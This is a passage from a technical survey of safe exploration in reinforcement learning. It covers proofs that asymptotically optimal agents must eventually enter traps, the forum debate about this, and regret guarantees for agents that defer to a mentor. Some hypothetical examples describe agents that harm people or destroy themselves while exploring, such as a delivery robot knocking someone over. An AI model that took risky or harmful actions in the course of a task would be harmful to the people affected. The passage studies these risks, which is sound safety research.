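| 1/(*t* log *t*) | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/*t* | 0.0002% | 0.0000002% | 0% |

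If *b* leads to heaven instead, the same figures give the chance that the agent has not yet reached it. The agents in the top two rows may never reach heaven, so they are not strongly optimal in that environment. Those in the bottom two rows are strongly optimal in both environments, but they are certain to enter hell if *b* leads there, because their probability of exploring at each step goes to zero too slowly to prevent it.

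### The proof

The central step is Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything lemma. It applies to any computable deterministic policy π, any decidable context *C* that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps *m*. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow π for *m* steps in a row, starting from *C*. Each such stretch is called a trial here.

For each number *n*, the proof constructs another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has completed *n* trials, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program can calculate the new environment's probabilities, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there as well.

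Suppose the agent has completed *n* − 1 trials and is one step short of completing another. In the rival environment, it is then on the brink of heaven, and the best policy is worth 1. If the agent reached this point infinitely often, it could never have taken the final step, because that would permanently raise the number of completed trials to at least *n*. Its experience would therefore be the same in both environments. By Lévy's zero–one law, the probability that it will ever take the final step goes to zero on such histories, so its value in the rival environment would not stay above its value in the true one. By No Heaven, its value in the true environment remains below 1 by some fixed amount. The agent would fall short of the best policy in the rival environment by at least about this amount infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality. So for every *n*, the agent can be on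 the brink only finitely often.

Now suppose the agent completes only *n* − 1 trials in total. If *m* is 1, the agent is on the brink every time *C* occurs after the last trial. This is a contradiction, because *C* occurs infinitely often. If *m* is 2, the result for *m* = 1 implies that the agent takes the first step of π from *C* infinitely often. After the last completed trial, each of these first steps puts the agent on the brink, which is again a contradiction. The same argument works for *m* = 3 and so on, so the agent never stops running trials of any length.

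To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma to the policy π_E and the context τ from the definition of accessibility. The agent follows π_E for *k* steps infinitely often. Each non-overlapping trial has a chance of at least ε of bringing about *E*. After *N* of them, the probability that *E* has not happened is at most (1 − ε)^*N*. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 trials and 0.005% after 10,000, and goes to zero as *N* grows.

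An agent can't always escape by starting a dangerous course of action and turning back when the danger appears. If a program can recognise the point at which the agent turns back, that point is itself a context. If it occurs infinitely often, the lemma requires the agent to carry on from there infinitely often too.

### What changes for weak optimality

A weakly optimal agent may have large gaps as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time, so it can ignore rare opportunities. Suppose the way to hell is open only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is 20 times in the first million steps. A strongly optimal agent must eventually go through, while a weakly optimal one may stay out forever.

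Cohen and colleagues therefore replace "infinitely often" with "regularly". A context occurs regularly if the share of steps at which it occurs has a lower limit above zero. They prove in their second theorem that, for a weakly optimal agent in an environment without heaven, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The change makes no difference in the "Heaven or Hell" example, because an agent that has not taken *b* can take it at every step.

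The published proof appears to have a gap for trials longer than one step. It shows that the agent cannot be on the brink of heaven regularly, but this does not imply its conclusion that the agent is there only finitely often. The argument can be repaired if the agent is far-sighted enough to consider a complete trial worthwhile whenever heaven might follow. For an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns at most 1/2 per step, the repair works for trials of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is above 1/2. A more short-sighted agent might have no reason to complete a long trial.

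### Comparison with the failure of regret bounds

Cohen and colleagues note that agents designed for sublinear regret were already well known to fall into traps. One could have attributed this to how demanding sublinear regret is as a standard, and expected an agent with a weaker guarantee to be more careful.

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than a regret bound, and it does not penalize an agent for entering a trap. It still requires dangerous exploration, because an agent that never explores may always fall short of the optimal value.

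Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the true environment, provided that No Heaven holds there, whereas the two-environment argument in the previous section leaves open whether the agent does badly in the true environment. The theorem also covers events that do not affect the reward. If a delivery robot that is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal keeps getting opportunities to knock somebody over, it will eventually do so.

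Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not be sure and might be missing something enormous.

### The breadth of the environment class

The rival environments in the proof can look absurd, since an agent seems to have no reason to consider that the thousandth repetition of a useless action might bring permanently high reward. A commenter raised this objection under *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, the forum post in which Michael Cohen announced the paper. The class of all computable environments includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, but an agent that knows they will not change can do well without such exhaustive exploration.

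Cohen agreed that the true environment has an optimal policy and that an agent could follow it. But he argued that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, the agent must still either risk destruction or give up knowledge and perhaps better policies. He compared the cautious choice to slowing down science in areas where a discovery might be disastrous.

He is partly right, because a much smaller class can produce the same result. In "Heaven or Hell", two environments are enough, since an agent must take *b* to be strongly optimal in both. Rare accidents can also trap the agent even if the environment's laws never change. Suppose *b* gives no reward and usually returns the agent to its starting state, but leads to hell once in 1,000 tries on average. In a rival environment there is no hell, and *b* leads to heaven once in 50 tries on average. With γ = 0.99, repeatedly taking *b* in the rival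 environment has a value of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for *a*. An agent that gave up after 200 failures would miss heaven in 1.8% of cases, so it would not be strongly optimal there. The same problem arises with any finite limit on failures, so a strongly optimal agent also keeps taking *b* in the first environment and eventually goes to hell.

The commenter's point is still good if the agent has knowledge that excludes the rival. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with its main conclusion but defended a form of safe exploration. An agent with a good model can look for areas where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that nothing permanently bad will happen. For example, Shah tries unfamiliar foods without knowing whether he will like them, but he is fairly sure that they will not kill him. The theorem does not rule out this kind of exploration,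 but an agent that explores only in this way isn't asymptotically optimal in environments where the best reward can be reached only through an action that looks deadly.

Wei Dai asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead, since a Bayes-optimal agent may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen replied that such an agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better, but is not guaranteed to choose the right balance, because its choice depends on its prior.

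Another commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong and looked for a weaker standard that does not amount to maximising expected utility. The commenter considered comparing the agent only with policies too simple to encode the best answer in advance, or with the best member of some limited class of algorithms. The commenter found no satisfactory class, since even the class of fast algorithms includes one that picks the best answer by luck.

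### The missing time scale

The theorem does not limit how long the agent may survive, because asymptotic optimality sets no deadline. An agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" at first, in the words of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A designer could make an agent take *a* for the first trillion steps and only then explore. With geometric discounting, such an agent can still be strongly optimal. If its hardware lasts only a billion steps, it never enters the trap.

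The theorem does not imply that a machine with a limited lifetime will be destroyed during that lifetime, because the destruction may come later. But this delay does not justify asymptotic optimality as a standard, because the agent may take just as long to start performing well.

How soon the danger comes in practice depends on the agent and on how common traps are. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in 10 × 10 grids like those in their earlier experiment, except that each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. Averaged over 20 runs, all three did worse than an agent that left its exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues report that the three agents explored until they fell into traps, even though the agents' prior gave every unseen cell a 25% chance of being a trap. Because traps were so common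 in these grids, we can learn little from the experiment about how long such agents would last where fatal errors are rare.

### Does "inaccessible" mean incapacitated?

The theorem does not determine which of its two outcomes will occur. Shah thinks an agent is rather unlikely to become physically unable to destroy itself, so he expects destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that the alternative is hardly better. Nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would lose a huge amount of ability. They mention that staff at mental hospitals know a pen is enough to make someone capable of self-destruction.

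However, the formal definition of "inaccessible" is broader than this. It rules out only a recurring, recognisable opportunity with a fixed minimum chance of success. Suppose the safeguards improve after every dangerous experiment, so that the *n*th one destroys the agent with probability 1/(*n* + 1)². The agent can then experiment forever and still has a 50% chance of never being destroyed. Destruction counts as inaccessible because the risk eventually falls below every fixed ε, even though the agent may be as capable as ever. An environment that becomes safer quickly enough is therefore a third possibility, which is easy to miss if such an agent is called "incapacitated".

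The meaning of "destroyed" is also open. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They deliberately do not choose one definition, because the theorem holds for any event. Under a narrow definition, destruction might become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that have nothing to do with incapacity. A definition that is too broad might count an agent as destroyed when it stops receiving rewards, even if it has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine and so may survive in some sense. To show that a formal definition is possible in principle, they describe the set of histories for which a particular person would probably answer "yes" when asked whether the agent seemed destroyed.

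### The No Heaven assumption

If the agent already receives the maximum reward at every step, no rival environment can offer more, so the proof does not show that the agent must explore. The theorem is therefore consistent with an agent that stops exploring for as long as its rewards remain near the maximum.

A designer might try to use this exception. Suppose an agent could somehow know that no environment gives a reward of more than 1/2 per step. Action *a* in "Heaven or Hell" would then give the maximum reward, and the agent would have no reason to try *b*. Cohen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the designers decide to give the agent near-maximal rewards forever and build it to recognise this. They remark that letting the agent stop exploring would in effect freeze its policy.

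They also claim that the assumption makes no difference to the asymptotically optimal agents known so far, which try everything whether or not heaven is accessible. The claim is easiest to understand for Inq and BayesExp, which explore to gain information and remain uncertain about untried actions even when rewards are high. An agent would need a different exploration rule to benefit from the exception.

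### Safety in the limit and over a lifetime

Cohen had shown that, under certain assumptions, a particular agent would be "benign" in the limit. In the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, he asked whether one could prove that an agent is safe for its entire lifetime. His example is an ideal value learner, which correctly infers from its observations what people want. Presumably, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so they have a tiny but positive probability of producing exactly this sequence. An ideal value learner is therefore not safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1.

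In the long run, the share of flipped bits settles at a very low rate, and a competent value learner should be able to handle it. Cohen presumes that the agent is still asymptotically safe, although he admits that this is hard to justify without a concrete design. He is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. He is interested in whether designers could aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit, such as faster convergence.

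This kind of safety avoids the problem with asymptotic optimality because it requires harmful behaviour to die out and doesn't require the agent to keep trying things forever. But like optimality, it has no deadline, and a single lapse can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

One commenter objected to the post's title because the post showed only that nobody yet had stronger results for value learning. They expected that a PAC-type bound could be proved, under which the agent is nearly optimal by time *T* with a probability that rises as *T* grows. They thought asymptotic optimality was probably the best available guarantee in general environments, but that restricting the environments to MDPs should allow a stronger one. A PAC-type bound would give the missing time scale, but it would not by itself prevent a catastrophe before *T*.

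One reader doubted that the fatal sequence in the cosmic-ray argument would ever occur before the universe runs down, and added that an agent with more experience would need more false data to change its beliefs. Cohen, however, claims only that the probability of unsafe behaviour is above zero. This rules out certainty that the agent is safe, but not a guarantee that the risk over its lifetime is below one in a trillion.

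Returning to reversibility, one participant in the discussion proposed assuming a baseline policy that never strays too far from the optimal course, measured by the time the agent would need to get back. Another objected that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. The first replied that most actions that seem reasonable on the surface have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately, but the agents in the theorem are not limited to actions that seem reasonable.

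## Guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor

No algorithm can guarantee low regret when traps exist, because an agent in the running example has to choose its first action without evidence. A mentor who knows the environment can supply that evidence by taking the first action for the agent. When the mentor takes *a*, the agent learns that it is not in the twin environment, where *a* leads to the trap. The agent can then keep taking *a* by itself, and its regret is zero.

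An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor, but it never learns to work alone. A useful guarantee therefore limits both the regret and the number of questions. Existing results make different assumptions about how good the mentor is and how the agent recognises that it needs help. In most, the agent asks before it takes a risk. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead covers an agent that asks after it has entered an irreversible state, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object out of reach, so the help amounts to a reset.

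### Delegation in finite MDPs

Kosoy proves a regret bound for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") acts in its place, and the agent sees what the mentor did and where it led. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that enters a trap.
- With a probability above some fixed ε, it takes an action that is optimal for long-term planning.

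The second condition is weak. In a bandit with ten arms, a mentor who pulls arms at random meets it for any ε below 1/10.

The agent knows the rewards and starts with a list of *N* equally probable hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment's transitions and the mentor's habits, and the true one must be on the list. The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling:

1. At the start of each block of *B* steps, the agent draws a hypothesis and adopts the policy that would be optimal if it were true.
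2. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes it. If even one hypothesis rules it out, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities and drops every hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold η.

In the running example, the list of hypotheses contains the original environment with a mentor who takes *a*, and the twin with a mentor who takes *b*. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the other rules out the proposed action, so the agent delegates. The mentor's choice then shows which environment the agent is in.

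Each delegation gives the agent expected information of at least order ηε, because hypotheses with a total probability of at least η disagree with the rest about what the mentor might do. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln *N*, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln *N*/(ηε). For ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this bound is about 23,000 delegations, ignoring constants.

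Dropping improbable hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks instead of asking about every remote possibility. But the agent may drop the true hypothesis and then enter a trap without asking. The probability of this is at most η(*N* − 1), or 0.9% in the example. Halving η halves this limit but doubles the limit on delegations.

On Kosoy's scale from 0 to 1, the regret averaged over the hypotheses is at most a constant times

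η*N* + *c*/*B* + √((1 − γ)*B* ln *N*/η) + (1 − γ)*B* ln *N* (1/ε + *A*)/η²,

where *A* is the number of actions and *c* measures how costly recoverable errors can be. The first term covers the risk of dropping the true hypothesis, and the second the cost of changing plans between blocks. The third is the reward lost while learning, and the fourth comes from the delegations. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and *B* grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms are of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). In units of reward, the regret is then of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations, if everything except γ is ignored.

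The other factors can be large. The worst-case bound grows roughly like *N*^(3/2). With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and *c* = 0, the bound is smaller than the agent's maximum possible loss only when the horizon exceeds about 28 million steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed 55 trillion steps. The designer must also fix γ in advance, because η and *B* depend on it.

The benchmark in this theorem is the optimal policy, so the agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose one of the ten bandit arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The random mentor averages 0.1 per step, so an agent that always delegated would incur a regret of 0.9 per step forever. Kosoy's agent finds the good arm and keeps pulling it.

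The condition that the mentor never enters a trap allows no exceptions, and a rare lapse can do far more harm through the agent than it does directly. In the delivery robot example, the direct route through the crowd destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A mentor who takes that route once in 1,000 trips runs an average risk of one in 100,000 per trip. But if the agent sees the mentor take it and the robot returns unharmed, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the route is dangerous, because under those hypotheses the mentor would never have taken it. The agent then takes the direct route on every trip because it is faster, and the robot is more likely than not to be destroyed within 69 trips.

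*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) also starts from the impossibility of sublinear regret in multichain MDPs. The learner may request additional information, and the paper studies how much it needs and when to use it. According to Plaut and colleagues (2024), this information consists of sample runs from the current state, and the bound depends on a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the regret and the number of sample runs grow linearly with *T*, so the result is least useful when irreversible actions can do serious harm.

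### Mentee: matching a mentor in general environments

In a general environment, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and a finite list of hypotheses is unlikely to contain the true one. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for this setting. It resembles their earlier agent Inq, except that it explores only by handing control to a mentor, instead of carrying out informative plans of its own as Inq does.

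Mentee has a prior over all computable environments and another over a countable class of policies that the mentor might be following. Both priors have finite entropy, and the mentor's actual policy must be in the class. For each number *m*, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor from *m* steps under the mentor's control. It considers periods that start now and periods that could have started up to *m* − 1 steps earlier. Each of them adds

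min{1, η × expected information gain/*m*}/(*m*²(*m* + 1))

to the probability of deferring, where η is now a constant that controls how much the agent explores. When Mentee does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If the agent's horizon stays bounded, then with probability 1 Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero, and the value of its policy eventually falls no more than an arbitrarily small amount below that of the mentor's. The proof relies on the priors having finite entropy, which limits how much there is to learn. Mentee therefore eventually predicts correctly what both its own policy and the mentor's would earn. If the mentor's policy were better by some fixed amount, Mentee would change its behaviour.

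The mentor can perform poorly, but somebody has to trust it not to cause the harm in question. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They concede that if a mentor could recognise every risky action, letting it veto those actions would be better than their method. But in a complex environment, a mentor may be unable to recognise that a sequence of actions is dangerous, and may avoid it only because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

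Mentee's guarantee compares its policy with the mentor's from the history that Mentee has produced, so it has the same gap as asymptotic optimality. In the running example, the formula limits the probability of deferring at the first step to about 64%, however much there is to learn. Mentee therefore chooses its first action itself, with no evidence, at least 36% or so of the time. In one of the twin environments, this gives it a chance of at least about 18% of entering the trap immediately. The guarantee still holds if it does, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself through poor generalization when it acts on its own beliefs.

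Mentee ran in the same 10 × 10 grids in which Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. On average it earned more reward than the mentor or any of the three other agents. It lost some reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a source of reward and Mentee's approximate planner was slow to bring it back.

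The grids were a fairly easy test of safety during exploitation because Mentee's prior made traps so likely that entering an unseen cell looked too risky even without a mentor. The experiment does not show what happens when a fatal action looks attractive to the agent.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed a pessimistic agent to address that danger. It judges each plan by its worst result among the world-models it considers plausible, so one plausible model in which an action is fatal can be enough to deter it. It also leaves exploration to a mentor. Plaut and colleagues (2025) put its reward guarantee in the same category as Mentee's, because both measure success from whatever state the agent's earlier errors have led to.

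### Why the total risk has to vanish

Plaut and colleagues (2024) first study how to avoid catastrophe without also trying to earn reward. At each step, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs over all *T* steps is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's, on the same sequence of inputs.

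The agent never observes a payoff, so everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers.

Sublinear regret is not enough for this purpose, because it only requires the average risk per step to go to zero, and the total risk can still grow without limit. The table shows the chance of survival for three levels of per-step risk that all go to zero as *T* grows.

| Risk at each step | Survival, *T* = 1 million | Survival, *T* = 100 million |
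|---|---|---|
| 1/√*T* | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 1/*T* | 37% | 37% |
| 1/*T*^(5/4) | 97% | 99% |

Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret over the whole run goes to zero as *T* grows. The total shrinks because the agent knows *T* in advance and is more careful from the start of a longer run, not because it undoes damage along the way. In the last row, the risk per step falls from about 3 in 100 million to 1 in 10 billion.

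### Why a mentor alone is not enough

An agent that can ask its mentor on only a vanishing share of steps still fails in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfect and similar inputs carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove this with inputs that are random numbers between 0 and 1. They divide this range into *f* equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to *L*/(2*f*) in the middle, where *L* limits how fast the risk can change with the input. The mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other section.

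Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and on average half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

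Asking more questions does not help as long as their number grows sublinearly in *T*. The number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions and more slowly than *T*. The agent then guesses in most sections, and the small risks from these guesses add up to near-certain disaster.

This construction needs a mentor whose answers can follow any pattern. The positive results exclude that by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn. One measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two possible answers. For example, drivers who each brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, which may differ between drivers, form a class with VC dimension 1. With obstacles at two different distances, one combination is impossible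 because no such driver brakes for the farther obstacle but not for the nearer one.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be under some fixed distribution. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of inputs can force on the best learner. The braking rule does not have a finite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep presenting distances about which the learner is still unsure.

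### Local generalization

The agent also needs a way to tell which situations are unfamiliar. Kosoy's agent and Mentee use Bayesian inference, which is usually too expensive to compute in complex environments. Plaut and colleagues (2024) use distance instead. They describe each situation *s* by *n* numbers and assume local generalization:

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *s* and *s*′,

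where μ is the payoff and π is the mentor's policy. The left side compares taking the mentor's action for *s* with taking its action for another situation *s*′. If the situations are close, using the advice from one in the other adds little risk.

The later paper illustrates this with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If *L* is 0.1 per millimetre, treating one spot as the mentor would treat the other lowers the probability of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 0.01. If the risk rose sharply at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a bad description of the spots, and a better one would place the two far apart.

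The agent only has to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about. It does not have to know *L* or construct the description. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove is impossible even for smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

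### Three reductions

The earlier paper left open whether an algorithm can keep both regret and the number of questions sublinear in a single run of an MDP with irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues (2025) show that one can, using three reductions that each turn a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. As far as they know, theirs is the first no-regret guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

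The new agent is built from an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and sees the correct answer at every step. The agent instead asks at random with probability *k*/*T* and learns only from the steps where it asks. If the original learner makes at most *R*(*k*) mistakes in *k* steps, the new agent makes at most (*T*/*k*) × *R*(*k*) mistakes in *T* steps on average. For a class with VC dimension *d*, *R*(*k*) is of order *d* log *k* + 1/σ.

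**From few mistakes to little risk.** The second agent uses the first as its default. At each step, the default proposes an action. Among the earlier situations that the agent asked about because it did not recognise them, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance is above a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it follows the default. Some proposals will still be wrong, but by local generalization each mistake adds at most *L*ε of risk, so the total added risk is at most *L*ε times the number of mistakes. The number of questions rises by about 1/εⁿ for each action, because it takes roughly that many balls of radius ε to cover an *n*-dimensional space.

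The last reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. If the agent's total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most *R* in every case, its regret in an MDP is at most (*T* + 1)*R*. The MDP regret compares the agent with a mentor who follows a separate path from the same starting state. The transitions and rewards must also satisfy local generalization, although a second version of the theorem drops the condition on rewards.

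This step depends on splitting the regret into two parts. Let *s*ₜ be the agent's states, *a*ₜ its actions and *m*ₜ the states that the mentor would visit. Then the regret is the expected value of

Σ [*r*(*m*ₜ, π(*m*ₜ)) − *r*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ))] + Σ [*r*(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ)) − *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The first sum, the state-based regret, measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's. The second, the action-based regret, measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches.

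In the running example, if the mentor always takes *a* and the agent takes *a* ten times and then *b*, the agent's regret over 1,000 steps is 990. The agent spends eleven of those steps in state 1, where it earns 10 and the mentor would have earned 11. The action-based regret is therefore 1, and the state-based regret is the remaining 989.

The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the bound *R* holds for every permissible payoff function at once. To limit the state-based part, the proof can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probability of moving into a particular set of states. At any step, the probability of being in that set then differs between the mentor and the agent by at most *R*. Since no reward exceeds 1, this difference in location lowers the agent's expected reward by at most *R* per step, or *TR* in total. The action-based part adds at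 most another *R*. A constant *R* would allow linear regret, so the guarantee for MDPs needs the subconstant bound, in which *R* goes to zero as *T* grows.

### How many questions the bound allows

Leaving out constants, logarithms, *L* and *d*, the agent makes about *T*/*k* mistakes, each of which adds a risk of ε. Each unit of risk can cost all *T* steps, so the regret is about

*T* × ε × *T*/*k* = ε*T*²/*k*,

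and the agent asks about *k* + 1/εⁿ questions. Plaut and colleagues (2025) choose ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). The exponent of the regret is then

2 − 1/(*n* + 1) − (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) = (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2),

the same as that of *k*. The term 1/εⁿ is *T*^(*n*/(*n*+1)), which is smaller. Both the regret and the number of questions are therefore of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, but it assumes that the agent can recover from every error.

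With one dimension and a million steps, ε is 0.001 and *k* is about 32,000. The default makes about 32 mistakes, for a total risk of about 0.032, and the regret is about 32,000. Including the logarithmic factor raises the risk to roughly 0.33, and the constants may raise it further.

| Dimensions *n* | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Run length at which 1% of steps are questions |
|---|---|---|---|
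| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks on more than half of the first million steps. If it described its situation by the brightness of 1,000 pixels, it would ask on 99% of those steps. The paper's formulas allow a slightly better choice of ε and *k*. Setting ε = *T*^(−2/(2*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)) lowers both exponents to 2*n*/(2*n* + 1). This reduces the number of questions from 32,000 to 10,000 in one dimension, but only from 534,000 to 518,000 in ten.

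The algorithm in the 2024 paper asks more questions but adds less risk. The number of questions is of order *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), or 100,000 in one dimension, and the added risk is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), or 0.01 instead of 0.032. Starting with recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions in both cases, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

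Plaut and colleagues (2025) do not consider their algorithm ready for use. The version in their paper keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the mentor's class and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. For *T* = 1 million, a standard upper bound on the size of this approximation is 41 million policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about 10⁷⁶ if it is 10.

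### When the agent fails to notice that it needs help

The guarantee also assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues (2025) compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

Even rare detector failures can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the detector misses one unfamiliar situation in 1,000, whether or not the default is about to make a mistake. In the one-dimensional example, an average of up to 0.032 mistakes, out of the default's 32, then go undetected. Local generalization no longer limits the harm from these mistakes, so each could be fatal, and the total risk may double.

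In a longer run of 10¹² steps, the default makes about 1,000 mistakes. These would add a total risk of only 0.001 if the detector were perfect, but with the imperfect detector the agent can expect up to one undetected and possibly fatal mistake. The total risk grows with *T*, so the regret is no longer subconstant unless the detector's error rate falls as *T* increases.

A mentor may also slip occasionally. Both papers assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but a person may give different answers to the same question. A mentor who slips once in 10,000 answers would slip about three times in 32,000. If the agent asked because it did not recognise the situation, it acts on the mentor's wrong answer immediately. It also records the answer as a precedent, so if the default later proposes the same action in a similar situation, the agent may take it without asking.

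### The mentor as the benchmark

Plaut and colleagues (2024) measure the agent's safety only against the mentor's. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has a 37% chance of avoiding one for a million steps, and an agent with no regret may have the same chance. They argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, it may be better not to build the application. Even if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, the paper's bounds limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

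Guarantees about reward have the same limitation. In the twin environments where the agent can also wait for a reward of 0.9 per step, a cautious mentor who always waits never shows the agent which of the other actions is safe. An agent that copies this mentor has no regret as Plaut and colleagues (2025) define it, although it loses 0.1 per step against the optimal policy. The results differ in whether they allow the agent to do better than the mentor.

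| Agent | Environments | What the mentor must do | Can the agent surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's | Finite MDPs from a known list | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Yes, it approaches the optimal policy |
| Mentee | All computable environments | Follow a policy from a countable class, and explore safely | Possibly, and it did in the experiment |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024) | Any sequence of inputs, or smooth ones | Follow a policy from a learnable class | Not by design, since it copies the mentor |
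| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Multichain MDPs with infinitely many states | Follow a policy from a learnable class | Not by design, since it copies the mentor |

Kosoy's theorem does not apply to the cautious mentor, who always waits and so violates the second condition by never taking the optimal action. Mentee could act on its own beliefs and try *a* or *b*, but it would then take the same risk as an agent without a mentor. In this example, the agent can learn which action is safe only if the mentor demonstrates it or the agent tries one itself.

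Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a mentor and does not lead to the agent's destruction or incapacitation. They suggested looking for one between matching a mentor and asymptotic optimality.

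## Avoiding traps without a mentor

Without a mentor, an agent needs another source of knowledge about which actions are dangerous. A designer can tell the agent where it is safe to start, or give it a safe policy to fall back on. The agent can also treat its uncertainty as a warning, or somebody can reset the environment after an error. Each remedy avoids assuming that the agent can always recover, but relies on another assumption that may also be false.

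### Staying where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel count a policy as safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could still return home with probability at least δ. The agent averages this probability over its belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in, and must use the same return policy in all of them.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that three simpler definitions fail:

- **A list of safe states and actions.** Safety can depend on how often the agent does something. A delivery robot that takes the route through the crowd once has a 99% chance of returning, but one that always takes it will eventually be destroyed.
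- **The existence of a way back.** If the way back is on the left in one possible MDP and on the right in another, a way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which it is.
- **Return in the average MDP.** Suppose a door behind the agent either always opens or never opens, with equal odds. In the average MDP, it opens on half of all attempts, so the agent would expect to get through by trying repeatedly. Its real chance is 1/2.

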